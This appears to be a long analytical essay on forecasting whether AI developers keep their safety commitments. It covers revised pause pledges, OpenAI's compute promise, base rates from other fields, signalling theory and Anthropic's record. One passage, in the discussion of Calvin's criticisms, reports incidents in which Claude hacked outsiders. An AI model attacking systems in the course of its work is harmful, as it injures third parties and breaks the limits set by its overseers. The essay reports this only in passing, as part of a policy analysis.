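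The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

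| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed, not published |

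The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C, which fits the way it rounded the other scores down.

These grades can't serve as base rates, because the experts judged the quality of a company's safety practices, not how often it keeps its commitments. xAI published the framework it promised in Seoul and still got a failing grade, while Alibaba got a higher grade without ever signing the pledge.

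The comments on safety frameworks are more useful, because there the reviewers describe what each developer did to its pledge:

- Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI gave itself room to lower its requirements in response to competitors. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs.
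- Google DeepMind effectively canceled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also backed away from its pause commitments, though the reviewers' comments do not describe the change in detail.

All four are revisions rather than breaches, since the reviewers did not find that any of these developers had continued past a limit where it had promised to stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement with the Future of Life Institute's release, claiming that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The new wording allows that in some circumstances, but it does not show that any company plans to do it.

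The four cases also differ a lot. OpenAI's clause still requires it to be safer than its competitors, which is a much smaller retreat than dropping a pause commitment altogether, so a forecaster who counts all four as "dropped" is using a broad definition.

The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually gave up those bans between 2024 and 2026. Listing only such reversals would make the companies look worse than they are, because some revisions strengthened commitments. Anthropic, for example, now promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own main procedures.

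The panel's judgements warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panelists are known for their worries about AI. The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. But the finding about the pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

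Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' weights openly, because their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral was responding to its grade and did not explain why it never published the framework it promised. Axios published no reply from the four developers accused of weakening their pledges, but Anthropic reported in its answers to the institute's survey that most of the specific measures in its framework were fully in operation.

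### OpenAI's promise of computing power

People sometimes disagree about whether a developer kept a promise because the wording of the promise changes. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. It announced this along with a new "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

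Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

That summer, five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise. Altman wrote on X in August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team's.

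The original announcement gives OpenAI some support, since it said many teams would contribute. But "safety efforts" is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI. It could include filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which OpenAI would have to build anyway.

Altman's version could also be read as a bigger promise because it left out the words "secured to date". If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. Neither Altman's post nor the original announcement gave figures that would let outsiders check.

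A forecaster building a reference class could record this promise as breached, revised, kept or impossible to observe. It isn't due until July 2027, when the four years end. "Impossible to observe" seems the fairest label for now, because the reports that OpenAI failed to deliver are about only one team, and nobody outside the company knows what its other teams spent.

In a small reference class, one disputed case can noticeably change the base rate. Suppose developers clearly kept six of ten promises and clearly broke three, and the tenth case is disputed. The base rate is 60% if the disputed promise counts as broken, 70% if it counts as kept, and 67% if the forecaster leaves it out. Reporting this range is better than giving a single number that hides the dispute.

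### Larger samples from outside AI

The AI record is small, so it helps to look at larger collections of promises. In the 2010s, many companies set targets to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with such targets. Of these, 88 (8%) missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) stopped mentioning theirs and never disclosed the outcome.

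That leaves 633 companies, or 61%, that met their targets. If the forecaster ignores the companies that went silent, the rate is 633 out of 721, or 88%. The true rate is probably between the two, since a company that meets its target has good reason to announce it. Similarly, when an AI developer would gain by revealing that it kept a promise but says nothing, its silence is some evidence that it didn't keep it.

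The researchers also found that companies got better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets, but that investors and the media did not react significantly when companies missed them. This is a reason to doubt that concern for their reputation will make AI developers keep their commitments.

Political parties keep more of their promises than most people think. *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises* (Pétry and Collette, 2009) reviewed earlier studies from North America and Europe and found that parties fulfilled an average of 67% of their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were much more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not, and parties that governed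 alone did better than those that shared power. Such studies usually count a partly fulfilled pledge as fulfilled, but a strict judge of an AI commitment might not.

The finding about sharing power applies fairly well to AI. A developer can publish a report on its own authority, just as a party that governs alone can usually pass its own program. A promise that depends on what rivals do is more like a pledge by one member of a coalition, so its starting probability should be lower.

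The emissions targets resemble AI commitments because companies set them voluntarily and reported on themselves. But the targets had numbers and dates, and companies could choose ones they already expected to meet. The pandemic also cut many companies' activity in 2020, which made some targets easier to meet. Election pledges are harder to change than AI commitments, which developers can edit whenever they like. A party can't quietly rewrite its manifesto after the vote, its opponents will remind people of what it promised, and voters can remove it.

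Neither sample provides much evidence about how often promises to give up something valuable when danger arises are kept. Most emissions targets and election pledges were also unconditional, so nearly all of them came due, whereas many AI commitments are conditional and never come due.

For the promise to publish a security audit, the Seoul record suggests a starting probability of 55%, the emissions targets at least 61%, and the election pledges 67%. The 17% for weight security is less relevant, because it partly reflects companies' silence about things they never promised to publish. But an audit is harder to publish than a framework, because it comes due only after an alarming discovery and might reveal embarrassing weaknesses. If the trigger is met, about 45% seems a sensible starting probability, and anything from 35% to 60% would be easy to defend.

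### Turning a count into a yearly rate

Many commitments have no deadline, so the forecaster asks whether the text will still be in force after a set period, such as two years. A longer period gives the developer more time to change the text, so the natural unit is the commitment-year, which is one commitment in force for one year.

If developers dropped k commitments over a total of T commitment-years, the yearly rate is k/T. The probability that a similar commitment survives t years is:

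P(survives t years) = exp(−kt/T)

The formula comes from dividing the t years into n short steps. The chance of a drop in each step is about kt/(Tn), so the chance of no drop in any step is (1 − kt/(Tn))^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−kt/T).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers dropped 6 commitments over 80 commitment-years. The yearly rate is 6/80, or 0.075, so the chance that a commitment survives two years is exp(−0.075 × 2), or about 86%.

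With only six events, the estimate is imprecise. The usual statistical method for rare events gives a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.16 for the yearly rate, and 72% to 95% for the chance that a commitment survives two years. These ranges are too narrow if the drops were connected. A company that removes four commitments in one rewrite has made one decision, and other companies may then do the same.

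The calculation also assumes that every commitment-year carries the same risk of a drop, which is clearly wrong for if-then commitments. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model is close to the trigger. If the triggers had been met in only 16 of the 80 commitment-years, and 5 of the 6 drops happened in those years, the drop rate would be 5 in 16 when a trigger had been met and 1 in 64 otherwise.

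| Commitment-years counted | Drops | Years | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 80 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Trigger met | 5 | 16 | 0.31 | 54% |
| Trigger not met | 1 | 64 | 0.016 | 97% |

Leaving out the untriggered years lowers the estimate from 86% to 54%. Both figures are correct, but for different questions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the trigger will be met throughout the next two years and a 70% chance that it won't be met at all, their estimate should be 0.30 × 54% + 0.70 × 97%, or about 84%. If the chance that it will be met throughout is 90%, the estimate falls to about 58%.

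This method also puts some dropped commitments in the wrong row. A developer that sees the trigger coming may rewrite its promise the month before. It makes sense to count the period just before a trigger as a period under pressure too, although outsiders will often struggle to tell when it began.

The real record allows a very rough count for the pledges to pause. Anthropic's lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. OpenAI's lasted from December 2023, when it published its first framework, to April 2025, when it added its clause about competitors. Google DeepMind's lasted from May 2024 to April 2026 at the latest, and Meta's from February 2025 to April 2026. That is 4 drops in at most 6.8 commitment-years, or about 0.59 a year. At that rate, a pledge has a 31% chance of lasting two years.

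This figure is too pessimistic because it includes only pledges that developers weakened. Seven other Seoul signatories on METR's list had frameworks by February 2025. If all seven had made similar pledges and kept them unchanged until June 2026, they would add about 9 commitment-years. The rate would then be 4/16, or 0.25 a year, and a pledge's chance of lasting two years would be 61%.

The second figure is probably too optimistic for the leading developers. It assumes that all seven developers made comparable pledges, and most of them were less likely than the leaders to build a model that would test one. For a new, unconditional promise by a leading developer to pause on its own, about 40% is a reasonable starting probability that the developer will not weaken the text within two years. The probability should be higher if the promise already contains an escape clause, because the developer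 then has less reason to rewrite it.

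## Assumptions about what developers intend

Based on past commitments, a hypothetical developer has a 45% chance of publishing its security audit on time after finding that its model can carry out serious cyberattacks. An analyst who thinks the developer meant its promise might raise that estimate to 70%, while one who thinks it wanted good press might lower it to 25%. The record rarely settles their disagreement, because a company that drops an expensive promise may never have meant it, or may have meant it and later decided that keeping it would do more harm than good.

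Most analysts make one of four assumptions: that the developer treats its commitment as binding, that its leaders will do whatever they judge best when the time comes, that the commitment is mainly publicity, or that its staff believe in the commitment but its leaders feel less bound by it. All four came up in the dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the pledge to pause.

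### Binding commitments

A developer will keep a binding commitment even when it would rather not. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast" in this way. Mowshowitz records that some of them also said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

The best evidence for this view comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky, who began working full-time on the company's RSP in January 2025, believes the policy made its models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. Making them harder to jailbreak required help from busy people in many departments, who had their own priorities and ideas of what was dangerous, and the written commitment gave them a common goal. When people wanted to loosen a safeguard, others often objected that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its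 next public report.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, thinks Anthropic follows its published policies while they are in force and deserves loud criticism when it does not. He also thinks outsiders were wrong to treat any of those policies as permanent. If he is right, breaches should be rare and revisions fairly common. A forecaster who agrees with him should be confident that Anthropic will keep a promise due next month, and much less confident about one due in three years.

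### Case-by-case judgement

Karnofsky argues most clearly for leaving the decision to leaders. He thinks rigid commitments are risky because a company has to write them before it knows enough to choose well. He has a private document describing when Anthropic should pause on its own, but he does not want to turn it into a promise, because the right choice would depend on the political situation and on who found the evidence of danger convincing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also saw little sense in promising to act alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

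Amodei's statements fit this assumption too. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In that passage he names no test result that would change his mind, so the condition depends only on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

The assumption also explains why Anthropic sometimes stands firm. In February 2026 it took a public stand against the US Department of War that Amodei says could have seriously damaged the company, and it also dropped its pledge to pause. Leaders who judge each case separately could easily do both. A company that felt bound by its word would have kept the pledge, and one that cared only about its image could have improved it in safer ways than fighting the government. Mowshowitz concludes that there is more hope of a developer taking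 a stand now than of it taking a particular stand later.

This assumption can be unflattering. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the dispute, thinks he would have predicted Anthropic and OpenAI better if he had expected their leaders to talk themselves into breaking promises for the greater good. If leaders decide case by case, who can overrule them also matters a lot. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that the company was untrustworthy unless it changed its governance. Mowshowitz has little faith in the Long-Term Benefit Trust because of who sits on it and what Anthropic has done.

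### Publicity

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) explains in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks meant Anthropic was frightening people to get regulations that suited it. Sacks was attacking the company's warnings, but the argument also applies to promises, which are easy to make, earn trust immediately and may not have to be kept for years.

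Anthropic benefited from the RSP. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the rewrite, wrote that the company and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas agreed that it played some role in recruitment but doubted that it had weakened regulation, because its supporters hoped governments would write similar commitments into law.

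But a company can also profit from a promise it intends to keep, so these benefits are weak evidence of insincerity. Albergotti, drawing on years of experience with corporate claims, thinks Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that Amodei blames a "crisis of trust" in which ordinary people always suspect companies of devising new ways to cheat them.

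Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, makes a similar forecast without relying on a theory of developers' motives. As far as he can recall, AI companies have broken every promise to do something expensive for safety as soon as they had to pay for it. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google in a deal that included an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the deal.

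Anthropic's protections against biological weapons look like a second exception. The company introduced them as promised, and Amodei says they still hurt its business. Yudkowsky's rule fits the pledges to pause much better, perhaps because pausing would cost a company far more than these protections do.

### A divided company

Karnofsky had always described the RSP to Habryka as a weaker kind of commitment than many Anthropic employees did. Both accounts could be honest. Thomas says Anthropic had no secret internal version that defined "commitment", so employees relied on what they knew of the authors' intentions, how the company had handled earlier cases, and drafts of clearer policies that took a very long time to finish. He admits that in 2023 and 2024 many of them, including himself, made the promises sound firmer than they now look.

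Staff could also see the change coming long before outsiders. According to Thomas, early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible inside Anthropic by January 2025, more than a year before publication. Someone who relied on an employee's assurance in the meantime may have been trusting a policy that the employee's colleagues already hoped to replace.

People at Anthropic still don't all agree. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that it may not be safe to release their internal models or to keep training stronger ones. If leaders don't share this concern, a company could break a promise to hold back a model despite strong internal support for keeping it.

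Habryka rejects the explanation that the employees who reassured him had themselves been deceived. He says they were senior enough to have drafted the policy and were probably involved in changing it. A forecaster can leave that question open, because an employee's sincere belief in a promise is good evidence that the employee will object or resign if the company breaks it, but much weaker evidence of what the company will do.

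### What the two sides disagreed about

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly agreed. They disagreed mainly about what Anthropic had originally promised. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

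In 2023 Hubinger claimed that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he explained that he had meant the text was clear, not that Anthropic would never change it. One participant compared this to a website operator that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is partly fair, because people who ask about a policy usually want to know what will happen to them. But Hubinger says he was always open about the theory behind RSPs, which depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now thinks people should put less faith in that theory.

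They also disagree about the word "commitment". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described version 3.0 as an attempt to find which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a company can't find this out by making firm commitments and then replacing them, because such commitments were never firm. Thomas suggested the wording "committed to under this policy", while Mowshowitz prefers "intending". A forecaster can ignore the label and ask what the developer would lose by changing the text.

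The two sides hardly disagree about how difficult it is to protect models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had been telling people that no company could do it without drastic measures, so Anthropic would change its requirement for such security before it had to meet it. Karnofsky later wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in the two years or so that might be available without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Someone who knew enough about computer security could therefore have predicted a revision without knowing whether Anthropic was sincere.

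### The older promise about the frontier

Some critics felt this had happened before. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to "push the frontier", meaning advance the capabilities of the most powerful AI. They gave this as a reason to worry less about Anthropic's part in the race. Anthropic later built some of the leading models, and its defenders pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) instead.

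Mowshowitz had believed the same thing. He says Anthropic must have known that people were making major life decisions based on that belief, yet he saw no sign that anyone corrected them. The company's defenders answer that it never made such a promise. Robert Long, a commentator on the dispute, suggested that Anthropic's official statements did not strictly imply the promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of it and benefited. Habryka accepts that most of the evidence is private and that outsiders can't easily judge it. Thomas thinks this talk did considerably more than the RSP to attract recruits who cared about safety.

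Amodei now argues almost the opposite. In October 2026 he wrote that Anthropic can do far more to raise standards across the industry if it is at the frontier, and that he has learned this repeatedly. Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Amodei also accepts that a company can raise standards from second place.

This case shouldn't be counted in a reference class as a clearly broken promise, since nobody can produce the text. It does suggest giving little weight to unwritten assurances, because without a text, outsiders can't say what would count as a breach and the company can change its mind without announcing it.

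### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of when to believe people who have a reason to exaggerate. A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify or enforce it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages, and their standard example is easy to adapt to AI.

Suppose a developer's carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The public wants to trust the developer exactly as much as it deserves, but the developer wants 0.1 more trust than that. The public can't believe precise claims, because every developer would overstate its number. At best, the developer can choose between two believable messages, "careful" and "not very careful".

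Call the dividing line a. Developers below it get an average trust of a/2, and developers above it get (1 + a)/2. A developer exactly on the line must not mind which message it sends, so the trust it wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between the two:

a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3

Every developer above 0.3 therefore claims to be careful, and the public learns only that such a developer isn't in the bottom 30%. If b is 0.25 or more, the dividing line disappears and the public learns nothing from the claim. This is roughly the situation when every AI company announces that it takes safety seriously.

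A safety commitment is some evidence of what a developer intends, because people get angry when a company breaks one. Mowshowitz argues that this anger was what enforced the old RSP. Still, a promise is usually easier to make than to keep, so what a developer does is often better evidence.

Michael Spence explained in 1973 what makes an act convincing. In his example, employers can't see which workers are more productive. The better workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. A unit of schooling costs a better worker 0.5 in money and effort, and costs the others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the schooling raises a worker's pay by 1. Better workers get the schooling because it costs them only 0.75, while the others don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can then tell the workers apart by their schooling, even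 if the schooling teaches them nothing.

The signal distinguishes the two kinds of worker because it is harder for one kind to send than for the other. Similarly, an expensive act is weak evidence of a developer's motives if an insincere developer would have found it just as worthwhile.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

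- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as Anthropic's original pledge to pause.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start and can't recover, such as months spent testing a model before release.
- Installment costs continue into the future, as when a filter keeps turning customers away.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back, for example if research on understanding models later makes them more useful.

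One of the report's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, which let OpenAI's ChatGPT come out first. The report compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic while Toner sat on OpenAI's board. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed Claude by roughly six months because of doubts about safety. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a great deal by waiting. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, and the strength of a signal depends on how much its sender expected to lose by sending it.

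### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done and asked what kind of company it really was. Amodei replied with his own list of acts from the past year that had been good for safety and bad for business. He thought they far outweighed the ones on Calvin's list. thezvi covers both lists. Spence's theory suggests asking what each act on Amodei's list cost, and whether a company with no interest in safety would have done the same.

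| Act | Cost to Anthropic | Would a company without safety motives have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk while AI regulation was unpopular | Perhaps, since Anthropic already had the kind of framework the law requires |
| Strict filters on biology | Frustrated biomedical customers, whom rivals court with looser filters | Only in a weaker form |
| Keeping Mythos, a powerful model, from general release between February and June | Revenue and part of a lead of several months | Perhaps for a shorter time, to avoid blame for cyberattacks |
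| Calling for government power to block models | Intense public attacks | Possibly, since the call committed it to little |
| The clash with the Department of War | A serious risk to the company's future | Probably not |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Quite possibly, since the limits also hold back Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Perhaps, to please Washington, though Amodei knows of no other frontier developer that has |
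| Publishing long reports on risks | Staff time and awkward admissions | In a shorter form |
| Contributing 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund | A large amount of money | Possibly, for goodwill before its stock-market listing |

The biology filters are the best evidence on the list for forecasting whether developers will keep their commitments. Anthropic promised them in advance, they remain a burden on the company, and competitors' less cautious filters offer a comparison. Amodei says the filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them. Fear of lawsuits would lead any developer to filter some requests, but probably not to annoy so many legitimate customers.

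The clash with the Department of War was a bigger risk, but it is less relevant to the security audit because it shows that Anthropic will defend a position its leaders currently hold. Holding back Mythos falls in between. Amodei believes releasing the model to everyone at once would have made more economic sense. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on the list required substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice, in ways the public could not easily see.

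Outsiders can sometimes see such pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models for more than two weeks because of US export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A forecaster would be wrong to count that interruption as voluntary restraint, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

Several items on Calvin's list are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The company had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, given Claude the lead in 26% of its AI development work, and spent heavily on speeding up AI research. Amodei described all this as ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down. Any company trying to stay at the frontier would do these things, whether it hoped to make AI safer or just to make money.

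Calvin also criticized version 3.0 of the RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. His answer supports the case-by-case assumption, because a company needs flexibility only if its leaders expect to decide later.

The remaining items are harder to defend, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better. They include a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals (goals the developer did not intend the model to have), and it later walked the letter back. A company without safety motives would gladly have sent that letter. The letter also matters for forecasting because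 outsiders often depend on Anthropic's own account of whether it has kept a promise.

Calvin's last item was a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated to congressional offices. The draft is worth comparing with Amodei's June essay, which proposed mandatory testing and more government power, as described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

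Experts disagreed about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI regulatory bill. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", while Charlie Bullock thought it "pretty reasonable", though weaker in key ways than a rival bill already before the House. Bullock pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers for fear that a president would abuse them. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi suspects that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

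Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said its draft bill did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he explained that some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the team was still working out whether and how to put them into law. His explanation is at least as consistent with divisions within the company as with insincerity.

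Counting the items on each list is a poor way to decide between Calvin and Amodei, because each man chose items that helped his case. The items also aren't independent. Wanting a reputation as the responsible AI company, for example, could explain most of Amodei's nine acts. If the acts were independent, and each were 1.5 times as likely from a company with safety motives as from one without, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5⁹, or about 38. Their shared explanation makes the true ratio far lower.

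### The delay in November

A few weeks after the exchange, Anthropic announced another sacrifice, a six-week training delay meant to improve the next model's security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build better ones, a period that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

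Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that this was publicity. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October stock-market filing, then presented it as leadership on safety after the listing. The company's shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though part of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining a major index.

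The same post concedes, against its own argument, that Anthropic probably did delay something, because lying in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. A six-week delay in a fast race is also a real disadvantage, even if investors took it calmly.

The 14-day wait is a weaker signal because Anthropic gives up so little by waiting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which six more generations of Claude lead to dangerously powerful AI. Six waits add up to 84 days, and Anthropic can still use the new models for safety research in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A company whose leaders think a long wait is wise but don't want to fall behind would also wait briefly and support a law requiring everyone to wait longer.

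### What each assumption predicts

The assumptions are useful to a forecaster only if they lead to different expectations. They lead to mostly the same expectations about promises that are easy to keep, since even a company interested only in publicity has reason to keep those. The expectations differ more when a promise is hard to keep or hard to check.

| What outsiders can observe | Binding | Case by case | Mainly publicity | Divided company |
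|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap, visible promise comes due | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An expensive promise is about to come due | The developer finishes the safeguard or delays the model | The developer keeps the promise or rewrites it, and gives its reasons | The developer rewrites the promise or denies that the trigger has occurred | Staff object, and the result depends on who decides |
| An inspector checks a promise that outsiders could not see | The work is complete | The work is complete where leaders thought it mattered | The work is thin | The work varies from team to team |
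| The developer takes a costly step it never promised | No particular prediction | This happens when leaders see a danger | This is rare unless it brings attention | This often follows pressure from staff |
| Employees explain what the promise means | Their accounts agree | Leaders stress flexibility | Their accounts are warm and vague | Their accounts conflict |

Anthropic's record fits the case-by-case column best. It kept its demanding promise about biology, rewrote its even more demanding promise to pause and explained why, and held back Mythos. The conflicting accounts Habryka heard are consistent with a company that is divided internally. Inspections would best distinguish sincere companies from those interested only in publicity, but outsiders have seen few inspections so far.

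### Mixing the assumptions

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one assumption. It usually makes more sense to give each a weight, estimate how likely the developer would be to keep the promise if that assumption were true, and add up the results:

P(kept) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here the w's are the weights, which must add up to 1, and the p's are the chances of keeping the promise. For the imaginary developer's security audit, suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 0.3 to binding, 0.5 to case by case and 0.2 to publicity. If the trigger is met, the chances that the developer publishes on time are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 49%.

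| Binding | Case by case | Publicity | Chance that the developer publishes on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

The top and bottom rows reproduce the two analysts' forecasts of 70% and 25%. The analysts agree about how each kind of company would behave and give similar weights to case-by-case judgement, so they disagree almost entirely about how to divide the remaining weight between binding and publicity. Moving 0.1 of weight from publicity to binding raises the forecast by 8 percentage points, while moving it to case-by-case judgement raises it by only 3.

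The weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a forecast close to the 45% base rate from past commitments. Comparing the two is a useful check, because a forecaster whose result is far from the base rate should be able to explain what makes this developer unusual. The two figures are not independent evidence, though, since forecasters partly base their weights on the same past commitments.

A divided company doesn't need a separate weight, because the weights can also represent the chance that people with each motive make the decision. Both interpretations give the same probability for a single promise, but they may give different probabilities for two. If the developer has one consistent motive that the forecaster doesn't know, the chance that it keeps both is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.1², or about 33%. If a different group might make each decision, independently of the last, the chance is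 0.49², or 24%.

The 0.4 may be more uncertain than any of the weights. With the original weights, raising it to 0.7 makes the forecast 64%, and lowering it to 0.2 makes it 39%. Because case-by-case judgement has half the weight, the forecast depends heavily on what the developer's leaders would gain or lose by publishing an embarrassing audit.

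## Judging what happens when a commitment becomes costly

In the audit example, the forecaster gave a 40% chance that leaders who judge each case separately would publish on time. That figure was based on a guess about how much they would lose by publishing. To make a better estimate, the forecaster can first read the promise to see when keeping it would start to harm the developer and how the developer could get out of it. The forecaster can then compare what the developer would lose by keeping, breaking or rewriting the promise.

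### Reading the text

Four features of a commitment deserve attention: how precise the trigger is, who decides whether the developer has met it, who may amend the document, and what escape clauses it contains. Escape clauses let a developer lower or suspend a commitment, for example when a rival does not follow a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a useful example because it was the last version with a commitment to pause.

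Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined its triggers most vaguely where they would require the most demanding safeguards. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The next was a model that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI scaling, which is much harder to test for. The safeguards were also vaguer at the higher level. Anthropic described ASL-3 security in detail and expected it to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees. For ASL-4, it wrote little more than that security should stop state-backed attackers, and it planned to add details later.

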